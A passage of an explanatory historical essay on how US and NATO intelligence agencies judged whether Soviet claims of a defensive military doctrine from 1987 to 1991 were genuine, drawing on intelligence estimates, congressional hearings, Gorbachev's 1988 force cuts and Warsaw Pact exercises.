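# How Western intelligence judged whether Soviet defensive doctrine was genuine, 1987–1991

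## What did the Soviet Union claim, and who had to judge it?

From 1987 the Soviet Union said that its military doctrine was defensive and that its forces existed only to prevent war and repel attack. In December 1988 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to cut those forces without waiting for a treaty and to give the divisions that stayed in Eastern Europe a defensive structure. Until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, intelligence analysts in the United States and the rest of NATO, the Western military alliance, had to judge how much of this to believe. Declared restraint, in which a state or company says publicly that it is limiting a capability it could build, is hard for a rival to check, and the same problem has returned with artificial intelligence.

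The forces belonged to the Warsaw Pact, the alliance of the Soviet Union and six Eastern European states. In *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, the historian Kramer describes the Pact as able to wage a large-scale war in Europe and as a means of keeping orthodox Communist governments in power. In CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), American intelligence agencies called the Pact's forces the "largest aggregation of military power in the world". The Soviet Union alone kept about 600,000 troops in Eastern Europe. Its General Staff, the military's central planning body, had long planned to destroy NATO's forces and occupy Western Europe if war came.

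Trusting Moscow too much or too little could do harm. Brent Scowcroft, who became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser in January 1989, worried that Moscow might coax the United States into disarming while keeping its own military structure intact, as Fischer recounts in *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*. *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2008) argues instead that the new administration's caution lost at least a year of arms reductions that Gorbachev was ready to make.

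### The two sides of Soviet doctrine

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined doctrine as "fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions", so a Western listener could easily take "defensive doctrine" as a claim about how the Soviet army would fight. Soviet military doctrine was a much broader official body of views, with the standing of state policy, on which wars the country might face and how to prevent, prepare for and fight them. *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization* (Kipp, 1990), a study from the US Army's Soviet Army Studies Office, traces part of the Western confusion after 1987 to this difference in meaning.

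Soviet military doctrine had a political side and a military-technical side. The Communist Party's leaders decided the political side, which covered the likely enemies, the probability and character of a war, and the burden society should carry in preparing for it. The General Staff did most of the drafting on the military-technical side, which covered the building, training and use of forces. Kipp dates the division to the years after the Russian civil war, when former tsarist staff officers and party theorists worked out a common doctrine for the new Red Army.

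On paper, the General Staff's side of doctrine was strictly subordinate to the party's. A new political line could still leave the war plans unchanged, because a government can promise never to start a war and still intend to win any war that someone else starts. Soviet officers held that winning required attack. General Dmitri Yazov wrote soon after becoming defense minister in 1987 that "it is impossible to rout an aggressor with defense alone", and that once his troops had stopped the enemy, they had to go over to a decisive offensive. An army equipped to do that is also, more or less, equipped to strike first.

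The House Armed Services Committee's *General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet Military* (1988) recounts that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already described Soviet doctrine as defensive in January 1977, and that his government later pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Ted Warner of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out to the committee's panel that these statements concerned only the political side of doctrine. Over the same years, the General Staff refined its plans for a fast, large-scale offensive in Europe, which its troops would launch after repelling an enemy's opening attack. The 1987 claim was therefore in part ten years old, and it had made no visible difference to the threat NATO faced when the Soviet Union first made it.

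Even a sincere change would have taken time to reach the troops. Steven Meyer, a political scientist at MIT, told the panel that the Soviet army first tried new methods in interior districts, studied the results, and then spent many years rewriting manuals and bringing units into line with them. An observer who saw no change in the field a year after a political announcement had therefore learned little about whether the leaders meant it.

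### The Berlin declaration

On 28 and 29 May 1987, the leaders of the seven Warsaw Pact states met in East Berlin and adopted a public statement of their military doctrine. The East German diplomat Ott (1987) sent it to the United Nations in *Letter dated 29 May 1987 from the Permanent Representative*. The leaders called their doctrine "strictly defensive in nature" and said its purpose was to prevent war, whether nuclear or conventional. They said they would never begin military action unless attacked, would never use nuclear weapons first, had no territorial claims on anyone, and regarded no state as their enemy. They also said they would keep their forces within "the limits sufficient for defense".

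The Soviet Union's allies were hearing much the same in private. Nine days before the declaration, the East German general Fritz Streletz reported to his country's leader, Erich Honecker, on the new doctrine and its pledges about starting wars, nuclear weapons and territory (Streletz, 1987, *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker*).

The declaration still left the main military question open. The leaders described what they were publishing as "military-political objectives", meaning the political side of doctrine. They also warned that any attacker would suffer "a crushing blow", which was compatible with plans for a counteroffensive. They proposed that both sides cut their forces in Europe until neither could mount a surprise attack "or offensive operations in general", with larger cuts for whichever side was ahead in a category of weapon and inspectors on the ground to check.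 They invited NATO to send experts, including soldiers, to compare the two alliances' doctrines before the end of 1987.

According to Kipp, Western reactions ranged from dismissing the whole exercise as propaganda to waiting hopefully for action. Enthusiasm was not certain inside the Pact either. *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine* (Stoecker, 1988) suggested that officers in Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany might dislike the revision because they worried about the defense of their own territory and their countries' importance in the alliance.

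### Reasonable sufficiency

The declaration rested on a principle that Gorbachev called reasonable sufficiency. He and other party officials generally defined it as a level of military power adequate "to repel aggression, but insufficient to conduct offensive operations". Outsiders had trouble testing the claim because nobody had said how many divisions or tanks this meant.

Soviet civilians and soldiers did not agree on what sufficiency meant either. Civilian specialists, whom Gorbachev had encouraged to join the debate, argued for forces no larger than defensive tasks required. The House Armed Services Committee panel found that these specialists had not specified those tasks or the forces needed for them, partly because the military did not share its data with them. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, preferred the phrase "defense sufficiency" and tied it to the level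 of the threat. He described NATO as ready to launch a surprise attack and carry it deep into Soviet territory, a threat that could justify a very large army.

Meyer thought that in Moscow's political arguments "you use the other guy's words, but you redefine them". He saw reasonable sufficiency as a political tool Gorbachev could use to regain control of the defense agenda, and warned against reading it as a blueprint for the forces. If he was right, analysts could learn little by parsing the phrase and needed numbers instead.

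### The promises of 7 December 1988

In his speech to the UN General Assembly in New York (Gorbachev (1988), in *Mikhail Gorbachev’s Address to the 43rd UN General Assembly 1988*), Gorbachev announced unilateral cuts to Soviet forces. No treaty required them, and he said he would make them within two years, whatever happened in the arms talks then being prepared in Vienna. Savranskaya and Blanton report that he decided on the cuts with a very small circle of advisers and never put the full figures before the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

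Most of the promises concerned Eastern Europe and the Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone, which covers all of Europe, including the western Soviet Union. American counts of the existing forces, from CIA papers of 1989 and 1990, give an idea of the scale.

| Area | Promised cut | Soviet force before the cut |
|---|---|---|
| All Soviet armed forces | 500,000 troops | about 5.5 million |
| Eastern Europe | 6 tank divisions, to disband | 30 divisions of all types |
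| Eastern Europe | 50,000 troops | about 600,000 |
| Eastern Europe | 5,000 tanks, later 5,300 | about 10,600 |
| Eastern Europe | air assault units, no number given | 8 units |
| Eastern Europe | assault crossing units, no number given | 7 units |
| Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone | 10,000 tanks | about 44,000 |
| Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone | 8,500 artillery systems | about 52,500 |
| Atlantic-to-the-Urals zone | 800 combat aircraft | the cut was a little over 8 percent |

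Soviet forces in Eastern Europe would lose about one soldier in twelve but half of their tanks, the weapon that mattered most for a breakthrough into West Germany. Moscow raised the tank figure from 5,000 to 5,300 when it included its forces in Poland. These tanks were part of the 10,000 to be cut across the wider zone, so the remaining 4,700 would come from the western Soviet Union.

Soviet ground divisions came in two main types, tank divisions and motorized rifle divisions, which were built around infantry in armored vehicles. In January 1989 a Soviet deputy foreign minister said that the six tank divisions due to leave held only about 2,000 of the 5,300 tanks. The other 3,300 would have to come from divisions that were staying. This gave some substance to Gorbachev's otherwise vague pledge to reorganize those divisions. Translations variously described the new structure as "strictly",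 "unambiguously" or "clearly" defensive, but he did not explain what it would look like beyond the removal of many tanks.

The specialist units were few, but analysts had reason to care about them because an army that does not plan to advance has much less use for them. Assault crossing units carry the bridges and ferries an army needs to cross a river under fire. Air assault units fly in by helicopter to seize ground behind enemy lines. Gorbachev gave no figures for either type, and American analysts took him to mean all fifteen units.

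Gorbachev promised no specific cut in the artillery stationed in Eastern Europe, and he did not say whether the army would scrap or store the tanks it removed. Soviet officials made conflicting statements about this over the following months. In January 1989 Gorbachev added a 14.2 percent cut in defense spending and a 19.5 percent cut in arms production, both over two years. Every Pact ally except Romania announced its own reductions, which totaled 81,300 troops and 2,751 tanks.

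### The judges

President Reagan, then in his last weeks in office, told reporters that history would regard the Soviet plan to cut its armed forces by 500,000 men as important "if it is carried out speedily and in full" (NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to cut Armed Forces by 500,000 men*). Several institutions had to determine whether the Soviet Union met that condition.

The CIA reported to the president and was not part of the armed forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) served the Pentagon, whose planners had to prepare for war in case the Soviet promises were not genuine. The State Department had its own Bureau of Intelligence and Research. The National Security Agency intercepted foreign communications, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each had an intelligence chief. These bodies often drew different conclusions from the same evidence.

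The agencies formally stated their joint judgments in National Intelligence Estimates. The estimate of February 1989 on Pact forces and doctrine, the first to deal at length with Gorbachev's promises, followed the typical procedure. All the agencies just named took part, and the National Foreign Intelligence Board, on which they sat together, approved the text. It then went out as the view of the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies' work. The phrases "we judge" and "we believe" in the text refer to the majority view.

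An agency that disagreed with a passage could record an alternative judgment, which the editors printed alongside the majority's view under the name of the agency's head. The director of the DIA did this on two points in a February 1989 estimate. He thought further large unilateral cuts in Soviet military spending were less likely than his colleagues implied, and he interpreted the purpose of reasonable sufficiency differently. Dissents could also concern minor details. In the same estimate, the Army's intelligence chief recorded his belief that a future Soviet tank might have a reduced turret. Alternative judgments helped a president see where the agencies disagreed, but he still had to decide which of them had the better argument.

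The National Intelligence Council, whose senior officers managed the estimates, also issued shorter memoranda, which did not all carry the same weight. A Council officer wrote the October 1989 progress report on the Soviet withdrawals and cleared it only with the CIA and the DIA. The drafters of another paper, on what Europe might look like after an arms treaty, warned that they were speculating beyond the evidence.

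Congress, which voted on the defense budget, held its own inquiries. In July 1988, a panel of the House Armed Services Committee heard from the deputy director of the CIA, the director of the DIA, a senior State Department intelligence official and four outside specialists. On the day of Gorbachev's UN speech, three CIA analysts were testifying behind closed doors to the Senate Intelligence Committee, and one of them went down the hall to watch the speech on television.

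Allied governments made assessments too, and NATO's staffs worked largely from what member states chose to share. The American agencies wrote in their February 1989 estimate that NATO would have to "sort out the real from the declared changes" in the Pact while its own voters were losing their belief in the threat and their willingness to fund defense.

### Three separate questions

The October 1989 memorandum listed the doubts that had built up about whether the Soviets were doing what they had promised, whether their force was really getting smaller, and whether the remaining troops might be more capable than before. Together with the older question of what Gorbachev wanted, these doubts come down to three questions: whether Moscow was keeping its promise, whether keeping it would reduce the Soviet ability to attack, and whether any of this revealed a lasting intention.

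Analysts could judge whether Moscow was keeping its word mostly by counting the tanks and regiments that had left East Germany and comparing them with the list of 7 December. The list was specific about tanks but vague about force structure, so they could be far more certain about the tank cuts than about the structural changes.

An army can shrink without growing weaker, so analysts could not judge Soviet capability by counting alone. Phillip Karber of BDM International, a defense consultancy, told the House panel that the Soviet army seemed to be moving from divisions and regiments to corps and brigades, which might reduce its number of divisions by 30 percent over 20 years. The panel noted that such an army could in theory fight as well as the old one. Analysts therefore also had to look at how the remaining units would operate in a war and how long they would need to prepare for one.

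Intention was the hardest to establish, because a leader can make real cuts for reasons that later disappear, or lose power to someone who opposes the cuts. Both analysts and Soviet officers had in mind the example of Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, who cut the Soviet military by almost 2 million men, close to 40 percent, and demobilized 36 of its 175 divisions. Anyone counting troops at the time would have found the cuts genuine. But after his colleagues removed him in 1964, the ground forces began to grow again and continued to do so for about 25 years.

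## What did Western analysts conclude before any troops moved?

For eighteen months after the Berlin declaration, the new doctrine existed only in speeches and articles. No Soviet division left Eastern Europe because of it, and Soviet factories kept building tanks. Analysts could judge what Gorbachev might do with his army only from his statements and the state of the economy that paid for it.

### The estimate of November 1987

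The American agencies made their first joint assessment of Gorbachev's reforms, CIA's *Whither Gorbachev* (1987), six months after the Berlin meeting. They judged that he wanted a stronger economy partly so that the Soviet Union could keep up militarily, and they did not think he wanted or expected large short-term savings from defense. The Soviet Union had modernized its arms factories in the 1970s, and they could supply most of what the military needed into the early or mid-1990s, so he could put off the hard choices for a few years. After that, weapons for the late 1990s would compete with civilian industry for investment and technology, and he would have a strong reason to hold military spending down.

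The agencies kept an open mind about sufficiency. Soviet officials disagreed about what the word meant, and it was useful as propaganda. But Gorbachev had also used it to demand efficiency from his officers, and the agencies thought he could use it to justify "far-reaching changes in the size and composition of Soviet forces". They thought it likely that he would eventually offer a significant cut in the Pact forces facing NATO, in return for military or political gains. That wording could include a unilateral cut made to win Western goodwill, but the agencies wrote about reductions mainly as a result of negotiations.

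US intelligence analysts thought that how far Gorbachev would go in arms control depended on the fate of his reforms at home. They considered a modest "rejuvenation" of the Soviet system most likely, which would shield the military from change and make major departures in arms control less likely. They gave less than one chance in three to deeper "systemic reform", the outcome they thought most likely to lead to sizable negotiated cuts. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency was more doubtful, and added a footnote saying that Gorbachev would not be in a position to reduce overall defense spending during the period of the estimate. The director of the National Security Agency rejected the whole analysis. He thought the economic reforms were mainly a way to purge the party and restore its control, and he expected a more adept Soviet foreign policy that would challenge the United States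 more than before.

The agencies also listed signs of real reform, such as freer prices, secret ballots and the repeal of laws used to jail dissidents. None concerned the size or structure of the army. The closest was a hope that Moscow would publish a fuller account of its defense activities. So in November 1987 the agencies had a forecast for Soviet forces but had not agreed on how to tell whether those forces were becoming defensive.

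### The public case for doubt

William Scott, a retired US Air Force colonel who had twice served as an attaché in Moscow, argued from Soviet books that the defensive doctrine was not new. In *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, March 1988), he quoted a 1971 handbook for Soviet officers that called the country's doctrine "offensive in character". A Soviet Academy of Sciences book had described it similarly, but the second edition, published after the 1981 party congress and four years before Gorbachev took power, called it "defensive" instead. A 1986 textbook still taught that strategy stressed offensive operations, and a 1987 book for officers resolved the contradiction by explaining that only the political side of doctrine was defensive.

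Scott treated sufficiency the same way. Brezhnev had told a party congress in 1966 that Soviet firepower was "fully sufficient to crush any aggressor", and Scott saw no real difference between that and Gorbachev's phrase. He also pointed out that foreigners could no longer subscribe to two major Soviet military journals, and concluded that Gorbachev's policy of openness was mostly for show.

This was good evidence that the vocabulary was old, but weaker evidence about what would happen next, because the idea of sufficiency was now being put to a different use. Brezhnev had used it to defend the army he had, while the civilian specialists whom Gorbachev encouraged were using it to argue for a smaller one.

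At hearings in July 1988, the House Armed Services Committee asked its seven witnesses to name any concrete change in Soviet military behavior that they could trace to Gorbachev's effort to restrain defense, and none could name a significant one. Intelligence agencies told the committee that they estimated Soviet military spending had grown by about 3 percent in both 1986 and 1987, almost double the earlier rate. Two weeks after the hearings, General Vitaly Shabanov, who ran Soviet weapons procurement, told an interviewer that spending had fallen in line with the new defensive strategy. His claim contradicted the agencies' estimates and gave skeptics another reason to discount Soviet statements.

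The panel's majority still concluded that Gorbachev's agenda for the military "appears genuine", because he needed to move resources into the civilian economy. Ten members dissented, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of MiGs and Plowshares* (1988). They argued that the Soviets had done very little to demonstrate that they had really stopped emphasizing offensive operations.

Frank Carlucci, the US defense secretary, made the same argument in Moscow on 1 August, telling 200 senior officers at the General Staff's academy that he saw "no shift of emphasis to the kind of forces traditionally associated with defense". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Carlucci Rejects Soviet Claim on Military Policy*, he accepted that large changes in force structure take time, but said that no prudent soldier would alter his own posture before he saw evidence of them. Until then, he said, the United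 States would keep strengthening its forces.

Carlucci was more specific four weeks later, in a Wall Street Journal column of 30 August that Air & Space Forces Magazine summarized. He thought the Soviet army's emphasis on tanks, motorized artillery, bridging equipment based well forward, and operational maneuver groups was inconsistent with a defensive doctrine. Operational maneuver groups were large armored formations meant to break into NATO's rear early in a war. An army defending its own ground needs some tanks and a good deal of artillery, but it has much less reason to keep bridging equipment near the border, since the rivers it would have to cross under fire lie on the other side. Moscow could remove that equipment, and outsiders could look for it.

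### Forecasts of a unilateral cut

American analysts believed Moscow's promise to withdraw from Afghanistan, where the Soviet army had been fighting since 1979. In CIA's *USSR* (1988), a special estimate of March 1988, the agencies judged that the decision to leave was firm and put the odds of delay or reversal at perhaps less than one in five. They expected troops to start leaving that year even if peace talks failed. They based this confidence on the burden of the war and Soviet pessimism about winning it. In Europe, where the Soviet army was not at war, the case for withdrawal rested on economic pressure, which worked more slowly.

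In a paper issued in June 1988, the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis concluded that there was "a good chance" Gorbachev would turn to unilateral defense cuts by the end of the decade. The analysts reasoned that his program to modernize industry was going badly, particularly in machinery, and that this gave him a powerful incentive to cut weapons procurement and perhaps the number of men under arms. They also thought the army was so large that he would have little trouble finding parts of it to call excessive. MacEachin, the office's director at the time, later quoted the paper in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*.

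MacEachin chose this passage while defending his agency's record, and the same paper also contains a forecast that defense spending would stay high, either holding flat or growing slowly. But the prediction was in writing six months before Gorbachev's speech, and according to MacEachin, few others shared it at the time.

Most witnesses at the House hearings doubted that Gorbachev would make deep unilateral cuts. Senior Soviet officers had repeatedly said they opposed such cuts, and Shabanov insisted in his July interview that any effort to reduce spending on offensive weapons "cannot be unilateral". Several witnesses also recalled Khrushchev's ouster. The House Armed Services Committee panel concluded that deep unilateral cuts were too risky for Gorbachev. It thought he could more safely trim forces in Asia or slow the modernization of air defenses, which would save money without affecting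 the balance in Central Europe.

By October a senior American official was publicly raising the possibility of a unilateral Soviet cut. In the speech *Recent Developments in the Soviet Union and Implications for U.S. Security Policy*, Gates (1988), the CIA's deputy director, told a scientific audience that American intelligence saw "no slackening of Soviet weapons production or programs". He also told them to expect bold initiatives, perhaps including unilateral reductions in conventional forces. He presented these initiatives as a danger because they would severely test NATO's cohesion.

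The agencies' last joint word before the speech was a special estimate on arms control in Europe, which used information available on 17 November 1988. They believed that the Pact preferred to trade reductions with NATO, since a trade would preserve the military balance, but that it probably knew such a deal could take years. In the meantime, they expected it to work on Western opinion so that NATO governments would find it harder to maintain defense spending. The CIA's special estimate contained three forecasts about what Moscow might do outside the talks:

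- The Soviets could make large political gains in Western Europe, at tolerable risk, by removing some of their forces from Eastern Europe, "especially all from Hungary". The agencies said they lacked the evidence to predict whether or when this would happen.
- They might withdraw some short-range missile launchers to please West Germany, though the agencies thought this unlikely.
- They might present the restructuring of their ground forces as a unilateral reduction. The agencies judged that the restructuring already under way was meant mainly to make units more effective in prolonged conventional combat against NATO.

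The last of these was the most important for the question of doctrine. Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, had explained to the House panel why a reorganization could look defensive without being so. Reformers in the Soviet military worried that their political leaders might not let them strike first. They wanted a more streamlined army that could absorb NATO's opening attack, especially from the air, and then counterattack decisively. Such an army would train and equip itself for defense and would also be better at fighting a long war. Western observers who saw only the new organization charts could not tell which purpose came first.

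The way the agencies wrote estimates may also have made their forecasts less definite. According to a historical commentary on the May 1988 estimate *Soviet Policy toward Eastern Europe under Gorbachev*, the search for consensus among agencies usually removed sharp language and pointed findings. The commentary also describes hardliners in the Defense Department and at the top of the CIA as suspicious of Gorbachev's motives. The CIA office wrote of a "good chance" in June, but the joint estimate of November offered only a possibility with no date.

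### The forecasts and the speech

Gorbachev spoke in New York twenty days after the cutoff date for the November estimate.

| Special estimate, November 1988 | Speech, 7 December 1988 |
|---|---|
| The Pact prefers cuts that NATO matches | Cuts that do not depend on NATO |
| Some Soviet forces might leave Eastern Europe; timing unknown | 50,000 troops and six tank divisions to leave within two years |
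| Hungary the likeliest place, perhaps for a complete withdrawal | Tank divisions to leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary; a complete withdrawal from none of them |
| Withdrawal of short-range missile launchers unlikely | No such promise |
| Moscow might present restructuring as a reduction | A reduction and a restructuring, promised together |
| The Pact will reject a NATO plan costing it about 25,000 tanks | 10,000 Soviet tanks to go, with nothing asked in return |
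| No forecast for the armed forces as a whole | 500,000 fewer troops |

The agencies were right that Moscow might act alone and why, but they badly underestimated the scale. The rumor in the summer of 1988 was that two divisions would leave Hungary, and Gorbachev promised to withdraw six from three countries. The agencies had described NATO's proposal on tanks as a demand for "gigantic cuts" that the Pact would never accept, yet Gorbachev now offered two-fifths of those cuts without asking for anything in return. His allies soon added 2,751 tanks, which brought the total to about half. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the British minister David Mellor had cited a production rate of eight tanks a day that year. At that rate, the 10,000 tanks Gorbachev offered to cut were nearly three and a half years' output.

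By February 1989 the CIA and its partner agencies had changed their view of where Soviet forces were heading. They judged, in an estimate completed that month, that the planned cuts would reverse the long growth in the size and offensive capabilities of Warsaw Pact forces.

The warning about restructuring still applied after Gorbachev's speech. He had promised a real reduction, not just a reorganization under a new name, but he had not said how the remaining divisions would be structured. Analysts had yet to find out whether the new structure would follow a new plan or the one they had been watching.

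Gorbachev's speech covered everything on Carlucci's list except the operational maneuver groups. He focused on tanks, but he also included artillery and announced that the assault crossing units, which held the forward bridging equipment, would leave Eastern Europe. This overlap does not show that Gorbachev was answering Carlucci, since the House panel had heard the same suggestion about bridging equipment in July, and any staff officer asked what an attacking army needs would probably have produced a similar list.

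### Was doubt the right conclusion?

The skeptics were right about Soviet forces in 1988. The army in East Germany could still launch the offensive it had been built for, and even witnesses who thought Gorbachev sincere agreed on that. A NATO commander who reduced his defenses that summer would have had only Soviet statements to rely on.

The same evidence was a much weaker guide to what Gorbachev intended. As Carlucci himself conceded, the Soviet army changed too slowly for its state in mid-1988 to show whether Gorbachev was sincere or bluffing. Several House witnesses attributed the rise in spending to a five-year plan that predated Gorbachev's leadership and to the start-up costs of new missiles.

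There was better evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. The Soviet Union had accepted unequal cuts and inspections on its own soil to get a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and it was leaving Afghanistan. Defense was taking an estimated 15 to 17 percent of its national output, which gave him a reason to cut forces regardless of his goodwill. The CIA's Soviet office started from that motive and came closest to predicting what he did. The House panel saw the motive too but gave more weight to the generals' objections and to Khrushchev's fall. Its reading of Soviet politics was reasonable but wrong. The panel could hardly have foreseen that Gorbachev would get around such opposition by keeping the full figures from the Politburo.

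A more avoidable mistake was to hold doubts that no withdrawal, however large, could remove. A few House witnesses were drawn to the idea that any unilateral Soviet step was almost by definition militarily insignificant, because Gorbachev lacked the power to take a significant one alone. Other witnesses set thresholds, but these varied widely. Karber wanted about 13 divisions withdrawn from Eastern Europe, though he also said that even an army cut in half could still threaten Central Europe if it kept strong forces forward. Others would have accepted the withdrawal of two armies, a freeze on defense spending or a 25 percent cut in the armed forces. In December and January, Gorbachev promised to withdraw six divisions, which came close to two armies but were fewer than half of Karber's 13. He also promised to cut the armed forces by roughly a tenth, well short of 25 percent, and to cut defense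 spending, which went beyond a freeze.

Carlucci's objection was more useful because he tied it to particular equipment before Moscow promised to move any. Its weakness was that Moscow could meet part of it with a small withdrawal. The Soviet army had only seven assault crossing units in Eastern Europe, and it could withdraw them all while keeping most of its tanks and guns in place.

The doubters were also slow to plan for the possibility that they were wrong. In August, the House Armed Services Committee panel found that Gorbachev and his generals were "far more prepared" for talks on conventional forces than American leaders were. It warned that the United States might accept a poor agreement or miss a good one. On 1 December, six days before Gorbachev announced the cuts, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, apart from speeches, there was no sign of him "beating his MiGs into plowshares".

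## Did Soviet exercises become defensive?

The Soviet high command kept its war plans in Moscow and did not share them even with its allies, so training exercises gave outsiders a rare glimpse of them. Kramer, in *Commentary on Soyuz-75 and Shchit-88 Military Exercise Documents*, points out that exercise scenarios had to resemble the plans or the training would have been pointless, but he warns against treating a scenario as a plan.

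According to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Exercises* (1981), the Soviet military leadership drew up the training plan for the whole alliance, so exercises reflected Soviet thinking even when they were held in Poland or Czechoslovakia. Analysts had a long record for comparison, since Soviet forces took part in more than a thousand exercises with their allies between 1961 and 1990.

The CIA later recounted that around 1986 and 1987, senior Soviet commanders told their Western counterparts that Warsaw Pact doctrine had changed, and that anyone who watched the Pact's exercises and training should be able to see this clearly. Outsiders could test that claim more easily than anything in the Berlin declaration, if they could see enough of the exercises.

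### How the West watched

Western agencies had followed the Pact's forces for decades. A speaker at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, listed their sources as published material, intercepted signals, overhead photography, military attachés' reports, agents and defectors. Agents could supply things that satellites could not. For example, a CIA history of their reporting includes secret photographs of Soviet maps from a major exercise, marked with variants of an invasion plan. The United States, Britain and France also kept small military liaison missions in East Germany, left over from the postwar occupation. Their officers drove around the country observing Soviet units.

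From 1 January 1987 Western officers could also watch Soviet exercises as invited guests. The thirty-five states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) had agreed in Stockholm the previous September on new rules for military exercises. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that Moscow had for the first time accepted automatic foreign inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) tied each state's duties to the size of the exercise.

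| Size of exercise | What the host had to do |
|---|---|
| 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks | Notify every other state 42 days ahead |
| 3,000 troops in an amphibious landing or parachute drop | Notify every other state 42 days ahead |
| 17,000 troops | Invite two observers from every other state |
| 5,000 troops in an amphibious landing or parachute drop | Invite two observers from every other state |

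States had to announce their biggest maneuvers much earlier. A statement annexed to the document required them to announce by December 1986 any 1988 activity planned to involve more than 40,000 troops (CSCE, 1986). A government that called out troops without warning them did not have to give 42 days' notice, but it still had to notify the other states when the exercise began.

In its notice, the host had to list the troops, divisions, tanks, heavy guns and helicopters taking part, and give the dates and tactical purpose of each phase. Observers received a briefing and a map. The host had to let them see enough to confirm that the exercise was "non-threatening in character", but could keep them out of restricted sites.

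States could also demand an inspection by a team of four officers, and the host had no right to refuse. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that in March 1988 the Soviet Union gave 36 hours' notice that it would inspect a NATO winter exercise of 14,000 troops in northern Norway. An exercise of that size required notice but not an invitation to observers, so without an inspection the Soviet Union would have had to rely on what Norway told it.

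The two alliances used these rights from the start. Ian Stewart, the British armed forces minister, told Parliament in April 1988 that the Pact had held eight exercises open to observers in 1987 and two so far in 1988. He said Britain had sent observers to all of them (Hansard, 1988). By then American teams had inspected three Pact exercises and British teams had inspected two. In October 1989 his successor, Archie Hamilton, said that Pact exercises had complied with the Stockholm rules (Hansard, 1989).

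Complying with the Stockholm rules did not show that Soviet doctrine had become defensive. The negotiators wanted to make it hard to use an exercise as cover for a surprise attack, and a state could obey every rule while rehearsing an invasion. The thresholds were also based on the number of troops in the field. In a command-staff exercise, officers work through a campaign at their headquarters with few or no soldiers present, so an exercise that covered a whole war could involve too few troops to require the host to invite observers.

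### What the exercises contained

According to the CIA, the Soviet Union had by 1985 built its forces in Europe for fast offensives that could last weeks or even months without nuclear weapons, and the pattern of its exercises before Gorbachev tended to confirm this.

The Pact's staffs practiced whole campaigns in a series called Soyuz ("union"). In Soyuz-75, held in Poland in March 1975, the Polish army rehearsed fighting its way across northern Germany toward the Netherlands after a massive nuclear strike. Kramer notes that the planners paid no serious attention to defense. In *Comments on and Contextualisation of Polish Documents*, the German military historian Bange found from East German records that Soyuz-83 was even more offensive, with Pact troops attacking from the outset and advancing 240 kilometers in nine days.

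By the late 1980s, Soviet exercises were fewer and generally smaller. The Soviet Union held 25 exercises with its allies in 1987, 21 in 1988 and 14 in 1989. Some maneuvers in the early 1970s had involved more than 100,000 soldiers. By 1988, even Soviet commanders who disliked the new doctrine were not planning exercises on that scale in Poland.

This decline alone is weak evidence of a change in doctrine. Gorbachev was trying to save money throughout the armed forces. Strikes had crippled Poland in April 1988 and he was due to visit Warsaw in July, so a military display there would have been politically awkward. Under the Stockholm rules, any government could also avoid hosting dozens of foreign observers by keeping an exercise below 17,000 troops.

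The tasks that troops and staffs practiced are better evidence. In January and February 1988, Soviet, Hungarian and Czechoslovak forces trained in Hungary for defensive operations in the first stage of the exercise Druzhba-88 ("friendship"). That June, Soviet, Polish, Czechoslovak and East German forces met at a training ground in northwestern Poland for Shchit-88 ("shield"). Its theme was how a front (the largest Soviet wartime field formation, made up of several armies) would conduct a defensive operation in the opening period of a war.

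In the scenario for Shchit-88, "Red", the Soviet side, repeatedly tries to prevent a war while unrest and draft resistance weaken it at home. The political leaders of "Blue", the NATO side, are willing to negotiate, but their generals oppose any easing of tension and provoke a confrontation. With both sides at full readiness, Red makes one last plea for peace. Kramer argues that no Pact exercise before Gorbachev would have included such a political storyline, and takes it as a sign that Gorbachev was getting results from a reluctant high command.

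The scenario's account of how the war began deserves less weight than Kramer gives it. Siegfried Lautsch, a former East German planning officer, thinks the surviving Polish papers were a handout for visiting ministers and party leaders, because the papers have no maps and carry a non-standard title. Bange finds his argument convincing. Staff officers could rewrite that account quickly, and they had good reason to please their guests.

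In a secret internal assessment of Shchit-88, an East German general praised the exercise for trying out new ways to bring troops to full readiness covertly. A country that fears attack needs this skill, but one planning an attack needs it more. The senior Soviet officer in charge complained in his assessment of careless planning and hurried decisions. Kramer thinks the scenario implied that Red would shift to a counteroffensive as the war went on.

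The Czechoslovak army and the Soviet forces stationed in Czechoslovakia held Vltava-89, a command-staff exercise, from 22 to 26 May 1989. According to the army's report, *Czechoslovak Description of "Vltava-89" Exercise* (1989), the staffs had to hold off an attack before they finished mobilizing, keep control of their forward defenses, and then deliver a counterstrike with the whole front. They had trouble deciding when they could strike back without violating the defensive doctrine.

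The second stage began on the seventh day of the imagined war and lasted just over two days. During it, the defenders used nuclear weapons against enemy troops who had broken into their defenses. According to the report, this let commanders and staffs recover "somewhat lost" practical skills in directing nuclear strikes.

The trouble with timing is better evidence that the new doctrine was genuine than anything in the Shchit-88 story, because the officers were reporting it to their own superiors in a document they did not expect NATO to read. If the doctrine had been only a slogan for foreigners, a closed exercise would have been the obvious place to ignore it. The loss of nuclear skills also suggests that changes in training may affect what an army can do. Staffs that stop rehearsing an invasion will presumably get worse at it, although the Czechoslovak officers seem to have regained some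 of their lost skills within days.

### Two explanations for defensive training

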